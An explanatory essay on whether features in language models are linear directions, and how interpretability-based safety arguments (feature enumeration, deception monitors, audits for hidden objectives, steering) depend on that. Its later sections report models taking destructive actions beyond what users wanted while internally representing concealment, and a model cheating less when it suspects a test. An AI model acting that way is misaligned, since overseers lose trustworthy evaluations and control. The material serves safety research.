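# How much of interpretability's safety case rests on features being linear directions

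## What does it mean to say that features are linear directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about how neural networks store information. In the most common version, a network encodes each concept it uses, such as the language of a text or the mood of a film review, as a direction in the space of its internal states. This matters for AI safety because a model may mislead its users without its answers revealing it. Researchers therefore want to check its internal states as well, and many of the methods for detecting misleading behavior there search for directions. How much we can trust those methods depends partly on whether the hypothesis is true, and just as much on which version of it each method needs.

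The observation behind the linear representation hypothesis dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The name came into wide use much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they sorted assume the hypothesis without testing it, and use it to justify linear tools.

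### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. This list is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number, which means thousands of dimensions in a large model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token also has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, a forum guide to the field, likens it to a shared memory. Since layers write to this memory by adding, everything they store for a token ends up in one vector.

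A feature is a property of the input, or a variable in the model's own computation, that the activations encode. For example, "this text is in French" might be a feature. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three ways to tighten it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper that made the hypothesis popular. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because a blend of "cat" and "car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only what people understand, which is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structures may rely on chemistry that nobody has described yet. They wrote with the third in mind, which defines a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

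A direction is a line through activation space, given by a vector. If a network stores a feature as a direction, then the distance that the activation reaches along the line gives the feature's strength. Three dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let v = (1, 0, 0) stand for "in French" and w = (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "is a question". Both have length 1. They are perpendicular, because their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up the results) is zero. A text that is French with strength 3 and a question with strength 2 then has the activation

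3v + 2w = (3, 1.2, 1.6).

The dot product of the activation with each direction gives back that feature's strength, unaffected by the other feature. With v it is 3 × 1 + 1.2 × 0 + 1.6 × 0 = 3. With w it is 3 × 0 + 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.

Some properties, such as whether a text is in French, do not come in degrees, so a feature strength of 3 needs interpretation. For these properties, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number to measure roughly how much evidence the input provides for the property, or how salient the input makes it, when the model predicts the next token.

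A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a language model has to keep track of far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents features as nearly perpendicular directions, and a space of many dimensions contains an enormous number of those. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature also looks like a faint trace of several others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues argued that a network can tolerate interference as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

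Three tools recur throughout this field, and all of them work with directions.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, using examples whose answers they already know. A linear probe does this by taking the dot product of the activation with a learned vector, sometimes adding a constant, and comparing the result with a threshold.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute one by averaging the activations on texts that show some trait and subtracting the average on texts that do not. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may also capture other properties that happened to vary with the trait.

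A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training doesn't specify which features to find, so people inspect the dictionary afterwards and try to name the entries. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers at Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge.

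### Two claims in one definition

Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, as in the worked example above. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the features can be. Working out whether a text is a question may take a lot of nonlinear computation, but only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, has to be linear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum but has it hold approximately, for inputs from a given distribution, which is closer to what one could check in a real model.

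In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, returned to the definition and found it confusing. It mixes a claim about the size of features with a claim about how they combine. The first claim is that features are one-dimensional, meaning that the whole content of a feature is how far the activation lies along one line. The second, additive linearity, has two parts, which Olah calls composition as addition and intensity as scaling. Composition as addition means that when several features are present, their contributions add up. Intensity as scaling means that multiplying a contribution by a number makes the feature stronger or weaker without changing its meaning.

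The days of the week show that a feature may satisfy additive linearity without being one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), found that some language models arrange the days in a circle. If such a circle lies in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other days following at equal angles, Tuesday is near (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday near (0.62, −0.78). A reading along the first axis cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and a reading along any other single line has a similar problem, so the feature needs two dimensions. The day's contribution could still add to those of other features, and (1.24, 1.56) could still mean Tuesday, only more strongly. When the paper appeared at a conference in 2025, Engels and colleagues had changed "linear" in its title to "one-dimensionally linear".

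Olah fits such shapes into the linear picture by treating each point on the circle as defining a ray that runs out from zero. Everything on a ray means the same thing at different intensities, and turning from one ray towards another changes the meaning. A feature manifold (a circle, curve or surface whose points stand for the values of one feature) therefore cannot have two points with different meanings on the same ray, because scaling would turn one into the other. Within that limit, a multidimensional feature behaves like an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features, so someone probing for a single meaning chosen in advance still has a direction to look for.

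Olah therefore judges that the field could give up the claim of one-dimensionality, because most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions. But if additive linearity fails, Olah writes, "it's back to the drawing board", and questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights open up again.

Additivity lets researchers read a network's weights one feature at a time. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking the dot product of its weights, m, and the activation. If the activation is 3v + 2w, the result is 3(m·v) + 2(m·w). The number m·v describes how the neuron responds to French, and it stays the same whatever else the text contains. Without additivity, no such number exists, and a weight's effect on one feature depends on which other features are present. Researchers also lose the justification for adding a steering vector to change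 one trait and leave the rest alone, and for splitting an activation into dictionary entries.

Elhage and colleagues gave a toy example of a code that is not additive, which packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number. To store x = 0.37 and y = 0.5, it keeps only the first decimal of x, which is 3, and writes y after it, scaled down, to get 0.35. A decoder multiplies this by ten to get 3.5, then reads x as roughly 0.3 from the whole part and y as 0.5 from the remainder. Doubling the stored number gives 0.70, which decodes to x = 0.7 and y = 0, so scaling erases y instead of strengthening both values. They thought networks were unlikely to use such codes widely, because a model would have to unpack them before it could compute with the contents and because they would be hard to learn through training. They presented this as an intuition and did not support it with measurements of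 large models.

### Storing a value and reading it back

In the example with v and w, the same direction is used to store a feature and to read it, but in general the two directions can differ. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore split the hypothesis into a claim about storage and a claim about reading. The first, linear representation, is that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' values. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature has some vector whose dot product with the activation returns the feature's value, up to a small error.

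When the directions that store features overlap, the vectors that read those features differ from the ones that store them. Suppose the model still stores French along v = (1, 0, 0) but stores "is a question" along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is not perpendicular to v. The same text now has the activation 3v + 2u = (4.2, 1.6, 0). Its dot products with v and u are 4.2 and 3.8, but the correct values are 3 and 2. The probe p = (1, −0.75, 0) gives 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 because it is perpendicular to u, and q = (0, 1.25, 0) gives 2 because it is perpendicular to v. Garg and colleagues use features for cats and happiness to make the same point, that a probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store the other features but need not line up with the vector that stores its own.

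Neither claim guarantees the other. When many features are added together in superposition, a nonlinear procedure may be able to recover all of them even though a weighted sum cannot. Garg and colleagues proved that making every feature linearly readable takes more dimensions than nonlinear recovery does. Conversely, suppose a layer stores the strength s of a feature as the pair (s, s²). A linear probe can read s perfectly from the first entry, but when s goes from 1 to 2, the activation moves from (1, 1) to (2, 4). Since (2, 4) is not a multiple of (1, 1), the feature's contribution follows a curve. Olah's note treats successful linear probes as evidence about additive linearity, but this example shows why that evidence is weak on its own.

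Many probing results establish even less than accessibility. A probe that sorts true statements from false ones needs only a flat boundary between them, a property called linear separability. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts this with a stricter standard, under which a weighted sum can read a feature with small error on every input. If two features meet the stricter standard, a couple of neurons can compute "both" and "either" from them in a form that the next layer can read just as well. Linear separability doesn't guarantee this, and a network may be unable to compute much with features that are only separable.

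### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Software stores both a probe and a steering vector as a list of numbers with one entry per dimension. Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable, comparing them by the angle between them or adding a probe's weights to the activations.

A vector that measures a feature perfectly can be a poor one to add when changing that feature. Suppose someone starts from the earlier example, (4.2, 1.6, 0), and wants to make the text more French without affecting anything else. Adding v gives (5.2, 1.6, 0), on which the probes read 4 for French and still 2 for "is a question". Adding p, the vector that measures French perfectly, gives (5.2, 0.85, 0), which raises the French reading to about 4.56 but lowers the "is a question" reading from 2 to about 1.06.

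Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the difference between a steering vector and a probe to how each changes when the same activations are described in new coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is now measured in units half as large, so that every activation's first entry doubles. The activation becomes (8.4, 1.6, 0). A steering vector is a displacement between activations, so its first entry doubles too, and v becomes (2, 0, 0). A probe must still give the same reading, so its first entry halves. p becomes (0.5, −0.75, 0), and the result is still 3. Similarly, switching from kilograms to grams on a shopping bill multiplies the quantities by a thousand and divides the unit prices by a thousand, leaving the total unchanged. A steering vector changes like a quantity and a probe like a price, so adding one to the other makes sense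 only after someone has defined length and angle for activations.

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is complete only when it specifies which changes of description leave the representation the same. If any reversible linear change is allowed, dimension is preserved, so it still makes sense to say that a feature fills a line or a plane, but angles and lengths lose their meaning. If only rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling are allowed, angles are preserved. They treat "linear representation" as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the object they describe (a displacement, a readout, a sum of contributions or a subspace) and in the changes under which that object keeps its meaning.

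One of Yao and colleagues' examples is close to safety work. Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models refuse requests, and they used a single difference of averages in two ways. They added it to the activations at its full length, which affects the result. They also rescaled it and removed the activations' component along it, an operation that depends only on the line. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider each step sound but think the joint conclusion is stronger than either step supports.

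The objection has less force for someone checking one particular model. Yao and colleagues grant that the geometry of a trained network is a fact about that network, and an auditor usually has only one set of weights to approve. Applying the conclusion to a retrained version or to the next model requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. It also matters where the geometry is measured. Inside an attention head (the component that moves information between tokens), one can transform the vectors a great deal and compensate elsewhere in the weights without changing the model's output, so angles measured there are not properties of what the model computes. That particular transformation does not affect the residual stream.

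### Present in the activations or used by the model

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a layer with one neuron for red triangles, another for red squares, and so on for every pair of colour and shape. A linear probe can detect red without error by adding up the red neurons, even though the layer has features only for pairs and none for red itself.

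Lee and colleagues describe the same gap as one between the formation of a representation and its use. A probe can test formation, the path from the input to the activation. Testing use, the path from the activation to the output, requires changing the activation in the way the hypothesis specifies and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Evidence of formation may be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but an explanation of why the model did something needs evidence of use.

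### All features or some

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis that features are linear directions, and most later discussion has adopted the distinction. In the strong form, all the features a network uses are linear directions, while in the weak form some are and the rest may be stored in another way. Smith, a Google DeepMind interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, held that the weak form has good empirical support and that the strong form is speculative. In a later review of the post, Smith regretted not having called the strong form simply wrong. Researchers have searched for features with linear tools, so the linear features they find are weak evidence that no other kind exists.

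Smith also distinguished the strong form from an assumption that people often make along with it without noticing, that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. That assumption could be false even if every feature were a direction. For example, a network might keep a counter for some internal loop, which would be a valid variable but correspond to nothing in the text.

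The strong form has the same ambiguity that Olah found in the 2022 definition. Lee and colleagues list the circle of weekdays as a counterexample to it, and they are right if "direction" means a single line. But Olah takes "linear" to mean additive, and the circle is a linear representation in that sense. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the hypothesis has failed.

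The weak form has the opposite problem, because almost nothing could refute it. If a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that the weak form only claims that some features are. Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question, and that a testable claim has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if some weighted sum of the activation's components, plus a constant, predicts the feature's value on the stated data with an average error below a stated tolerance. They say the model also uses the feature if a specified intervention on the activation produces the matching change in output.

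Each of the four items can change whether a feature counts as linear. One network in their survey had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When researchers instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. Only the definition of the feature had changed. The layer matters because the theorems that support linear structure cover only a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear readings in the middle layers.

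Whether a feature has a consistent direction can depend on the dataset. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether the step from "two" to "three" has a consistent direction in 46 image models. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, it did in every model. Across kinds of picture, the direction from one carried over to another better than chance in 46.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 18.3 per cent for the step from "dry" to "wet". A researcher who tested only digits could therefore find a direction for "three" that doesn't carry over to other kinds of picture. Similarly, a direction for dishonesty found in one type of dialogue might not carry over to others.

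The definition that Lee and colleagues propose is also limited, because it tests accessibility and use for one feature at a time, whereas additive linearity concerns the makeup of the whole activation. Even if every feature tested passed, the activation could still contain something else, or its contents might not combine by addition.

The claims below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, additive linearity does not guarantee linear accessibility.

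| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | On stated data, a flat boundary divides the activations that have a named property from those that lack it | Every flat boundary misclassifies many cases |
| Linear accessibility | A weighted sum returns the value of a named feature with small error | Every weighted sum leaves large errors |
| Weak form | Some features that the network uses are directions | Almost nothing, because "some" can exclude any failure |
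| Causal use of a direction | Moving the activation along a stated direction changes the output as a change in the named feature would | Behaviour stays the same, or changes in unrelated ways |
| Additive linearity | Activations are sums of feature contributions, of one or more dimensions, and scaling a contribution changes only its intensity | A feature's contribution depends on which others are present, or scaling changes its meaning |
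| Strong form, one-dimensional reading | Every feature that the network uses is a single direction | One feature that needs two or more dimensions |

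## Which safety arguments use interpretability, and what does each need to be true?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Much of the evidence can come from observing a model's behavior. White-box evidence, which comes from the model's internals, is for cases where observing behavior isn't enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking for deceit from the outside is like looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may tell you something but aren't reliable.

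Researchers can use evidence from inside a model to argue that it is safe in four main ways. They could list everything the model represents and show that none of it is dangerous. They could also run a detector while the model is running, search for a hidden objective before release, or change something inside the model and see how its behaviour responds. The first approach depends far more on features being linear directions than the others do.

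### Enumeration: listing every feature

Developers would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie. Testing can't support that claim, because tests cover a sample of inputs and the worry is about inputs that nobody has tried. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that a complete set of features might offer a way round this. Nobody can go through all possible inputs, but it might be possible to go through all the features, and in some sense they cover everything the model can do. Elhage and colleagues had sketched the same strategy a year earlier. The argument runs as follows:

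1. Anything in the model that could lead it to do deliberate harm exists as a feature in its activations.
2. Researchers can list all the features. If they use a sparse autoencoder, this premise needs additive linearity for the whole activation, because a dangerous feature could sit in whatever the sum leaves out.
3. Someone can tell, for each entry on the list, whether it is dangerous.
4. If no entry is dangerous, alone or in combination, the model will not deliberately do harm on any input.

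The second premise can hold even if some features need several dimensions. A circle of weekdays might take up seven entries in a dictionary, or one entry that also records a position on the circle. The dictionary would be less tidy but could still be complete. Olah was relying on something like this, since features in image models often come in families, with the same detector repeated at different angles or sizes. But if activations are not sums of contributions, a dictionary of contributions can't be complete.

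Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and the number of features alone makes it daunting. Anthropic has found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. People can't inspect that many, so other AI systems would have to do most of the inspection that the third premise requires. Olah worries that the auditors would then have to trust the AI that does the auditing.

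Researchers also can't easily tell when their list of features is complete. Smith pointed out that a large enough dictionary could give every training example its own entry, which would reproduce the data without explaining anything. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes as six features. A larger dictionary may instead learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape. Adding entries therefore doesn't show that researchers are closer to a complete list.

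Smith argues mainly against the first premise. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something tacitly, by being disposed to act in the right way, without any part of it representing what it knows. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly because many small mechanisms together produce that behavior, even though the rule isn't stored anywhere. Some tacit knowledge seems unavoidable, because even if a player chose every move by consulting an inner picture of the board, something would still have to choose the move on that inner board.

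The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search through many continuations gave the first a better average result. The preference exists as a variable at some point, but the reasons for it are spread over the whole search, and no feature contains them. Smith suggested that goals might work similarly. Bacteria act as though they were trying to spread their genes, and are fairly effective at it, without representing that goal anywhere. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, researchers could inspect every feature, find nothing alarming, and still mispredict what the model would do.

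This objection would stand even if additive linearity held perfectly, because a complete list of what a model stores explicitly would still omit its tacit knowledge. It is less clear how much the objection matters for current models. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and offered AlphaZero only to show that tacit computation exists. Some kinds of deception may also be hard to carry out tacitly. A model that hides a particular fact through a long conversation presumably has to keep track of that fact, although it need not represent what it is doing as deception.

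The same regress later led Smith to conclude that the post should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept. Smith now thinks this refutes any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a meaning people can understand. A version that claims only that directions are the model's internal format, and nothing about what they mean, is easier to defend, though Smith doubts it too. These objections don't rule out using features to find examples of worrying behaviour, but they mean that a list of features with nothing worrying in it can't guarantee that the model is safe.

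### Monitoring: a detector that fires when the model deceives

A monitor has to find only one thing, or a few, and the argument for relying on it needs less:

1. When the model deceives someone, its activations differ in some consistent way from when it is honest.
2. The detector picks up the difference. A linear probe needs linear separability here, or linear accessibility if its score is supposed to measure a degree of deception. A dictionary entry needs enough additive linearity for training to find it. A nonlinear detector needs neither.
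3. The detector also works in the situations that matter, which will differ from its training examples. For a linear probe, the same boundary has to hold in both.
4. The model cannot alter its activations to escape detection.
5. Someone acts on the alarm in time.

The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, helps only if deception is one of those features. Experiments can test how well probes meet the second and third premises without settling whether features in general are linear.

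In 2024, Anthropic published Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which includes a detailed sketch of a safety argument based on interpretability. AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) is a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or their own actions, so a developer can no longer argue that they are too weak to be dangerous. The other two sketches are based on control (safeguards meant to hold even if the model is hostile) and on incentives. All three arguments were hypothetical and not company policy, and Grosse wrote that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

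The interpretability sketch begins with dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. Developers label some of the dictionary's entries by having another AI system read the texts on which each entry activates and propose a meaning. They also look for entries that activate when they instruct the model to misbehave, or when they disturb its activations until it misbehaves.

The developers pick out "features of high concern" from the labelled entries. These features, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in normal use. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. Lying, for example, is harmless when a model plays a dishonest character in a story. The developers monitor the features of high concern during internal and external deployment. If these features activate more than a handful of times, the company discontinues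 the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The rest of the sketch covers whether the readings can be trusted. Developers would test the method on model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, to check that the right features activate. They would also avoid training the model against the readings. Grosse argued that without that training signal, a model would need abilities well beyond what is plausible to learn to hide its activations. A real safety case would have to justify this claim, and Grosse had no clear idea how to do that. One commenter suggested asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature's activation as low as possible, and checking whether larger models are better at this.

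The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. The rule for withdrawing the model means that they almost never activate on ordinary data, and a dictionary generally learns only features that occur in its training data, so developers would need other data. They might learn the features from the model before safety training, or from its activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They might also steer the model towards bad behaviour, though a dictionary learned on a steered model may not fit the unsteered one. Telling the model to behave badly probably isn't enough, because nobody should deploy a model that takes catastrophic actions on request.

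All these methods depend on the feature looking the same in deployment as it did in the substitute data. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are easier to test because models tell harmless lies often enough to provide examples. Developers could learn a deception feature from games and role play, then test whether it also activates when the model assures someone that sabotaged code is safe.

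The Anthropic team replied that this was an open problem, as the sketch had noted. They suggested that it might be easier to use circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation, or a rule about combinations of features. Under such a rule, the alarm might sound when the feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" is active and the feature for "these thoughts belong to a fictional character" is not.

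Rules that combine features would help with the shortage of data if each feature is common and only the combination is rare. They avoid an assumption about transfer between datasets, but they rely more on additive linearity, which means that each feature contributes the same thing regardless of which others are present. Researchers would have seen each feature many times without having seen the dangerous combination, and they could predict what the combination looks like only if additivity holds. Analyzing circuits by reading a network's weights one feature at a time also assumes additivity.

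### Auditing: finding a hidden objective before release

In an audit, investigators get a fixed period with a model and try to work out whether it has an objective that its developers did not intend. They can use any evidence they like, and the internals are mainly a source of leads:

1. A hidden objective leaves traces in the activations on at least some inputs that the investigators try.
2. Their tools show enough of those traces to suggest what the objective is. The weak form is sufficient, as long as some relevant feature is among the linear ones.
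3. They can confirm the suspicion in another way, for example by setting up a situation in which the model would act on the objective.
4. If the investigators find nothing, there was probably nothing to find.

An audit that finds a problem depends only on the first three premises. If the tools miss half the features but one of the features they find leads investigators to a bad objective, the developers still know not to release the model. An audit that finds nothing also depends on the fourth premise, and any failure of linearity that hides features from the tools weakens that premise.

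Researchers can test the fourth premise directly, which is an advantage over enumeration. Amodei describes an exercise in which a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Developers could repeat such exercises with many kinds of flaw to estimate how often an audit misses one, even if the tools' assumptions about features are false.

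That estimate would apply to real models only if planted flaws resemble those that arise naturally. The blue teams also knew that something was wrong with their model, so they had no reason to stop early. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is a flaw, and can't tell from a long search that finds nothing whether the model is clean or the flaw is well hidden.

Amodei hopes interpretability will provide a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would use scans alongside training, much as doctors scan a patient, prescribe a treatment and scan again. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei expected scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models, including those at ASL-4, but the period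 in which he would "bet strongly" on the method maturing was five to ten years. He thought governments should not yet require scans, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

"Most" is a suitable target for an audit. It would not be enough for enumeration, where one missing feature can defeat the argument.

### Intervention: changing an internal variable

The other arguments read the model's activations, while this one changes them. Developers might do so to prevent bad behaviour, for instance by suppressing a direction linked to deception whenever the model runs. They might also do it to reveal behaviour that the model would otherwise hold back, for instance by suppressing its suspicion that it is being tested. In either case they need the following:

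1. Some variable inside the model controls the behaviour. If the developers use a direction, this is the claim of causal use.
2. The intervention changes that variable and little else. Adding a fixed steering vector needs additive linearity, because the vector has to mean the same thing whatever else the activation contains.
3. The effect holds across the inputs that the argument is about.

For prevention, the third premise has to hold for everything the model meets in use, so reliability matters a great deal. Revealing behaviour is less demanding, because the intervention has to work only during the test. If investigators suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested and it begins to misbehave, they have learned something important. They still have to check that they haven't just broken the model. One way is to add random vectors of the same length and see whether these have the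 same effect.

If behaviour stays the same, the result is ambiguous. The model may behave well whether or not it represents its situation as a possible test. Or that representation may span several dimensions, of which the investigators suppressed only one. They could then fix the experiment by suppressing the whole subspace. But if the representation doesn't combine with the rest of the activation by addition, there may be no fixed direction or subspace that isolates it, and they would need another kind of intervention.

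### What developers have done in practice

Anthropic had thought about misalignment safety cases for more than two years before it released one for a deployed model, Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk without arguing that this meets a level set in advance. They judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe, based on its capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

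The original plan gave interpretability a more definite role. Bowman (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had planned three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Interpretability might have supported the second. But models had become capable enough to do serious damage if nobody monitored them, and the infrastructure for catching them wasn't fully in place. The second argument almost worked, but the team couldn't rule out that an unusual context might occasionally make a model act out of character.

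They ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims and applying them to nine routes to disaster, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. Bowman mentioned interpretability mainly as a possible way to strengthen the next report, because the exercise had shown where a method the company had not prioritised would make part of the case much stronger.

By February 2026, interpretability had a small but regular place in these documents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the four general claims behind it. One was that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That assessment drew on interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. Anthropic also used "exploratory interpretability investigations", along with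 evidence such as the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, to support the claim that the model could not have undermined the assessment. Anthropic's wider risk report that month gave the investigations about a page.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a more elaborate argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. If white-box evidence plays the same part in that assessment as it did in February, it is only part of one of these four supports, so losing it would weaken the overall case but not defeat it.

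White-box work has been more prominent when it found something wrong. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the technical report released with the model in June, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping as it acted. Findings for Claude Mythos Preview in April were similar. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of that model's card, internal representations of concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them.

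These findings are closer to a successful audit than to a guarantee of safety. Each is a claim that something is present in the model, so it requires only that the features involved be readable with the tools that found them, and it would still be true if other features were hidden. We can be less confident that a model with a representation of concealment knows it is concealing something, because a readout can pick up information that the model isn't using.

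The overall risk ratings appear to depend more on behaviour. For Mythos 5, the headline result in Anthropic's announcement came from an automated assessment of how often the model misbehaved, and Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk very low. In September it raised the rating to low for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still low for Opus 5.5 later that month and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

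Outsiders have had limited ability to check how the evidence leads to these ratings. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument using only the report itself, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk remained low, but complained that such ratings are made by gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". If so, nobody can work out exactly how much the white-box evidence contributes.

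All of this describes one developer's practice, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may weigh internal evidence differently. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares those two companies' system cards with Anthropic's for transparency and for how far outsiders can verify them.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Behavioural tests are informative only to the extent that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than the company's other recent models.

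Suspecting that it is being tested may greatly change how Claude Fable 5.2 behaves. This is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The results came from a few days' work on a task chosen because the model was known to cheat on it, and peralice called them very tentative. But if the pattern is general, a tester whose model recognises the test could underestimate cheating by a factor of nearly five.

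More behavioural testing can't easily solve this, because the model may recognise the new tests too. With white-box methods, investigators can check whether the model suspects a test without saying so, or suppress the suspicion and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic took the first approach on a large scale, as cheema describes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43 per cent scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

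cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, or it might make a choice that it would have made anyway. To say that awareness shaped a choice is a claim about what the model uses. Readouts can make it plausible, but testing it requires an intervention, which brings in the stronger premises about directions and what else they change.

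A model's ability to recognise tests can also make white-box tools unreliable. Researchers usually train deception detectors on staged examples. If the model recognises the staging, its activations will reflect both the lie and that recognition, and a probe trained on them may learn to detect the recognition instead of the lie. The probe would then do well in staged evaluations but miss lies in real use, where there are no signs of a test.

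## Why might a network store features as directions, and how good is the evidence that it does?

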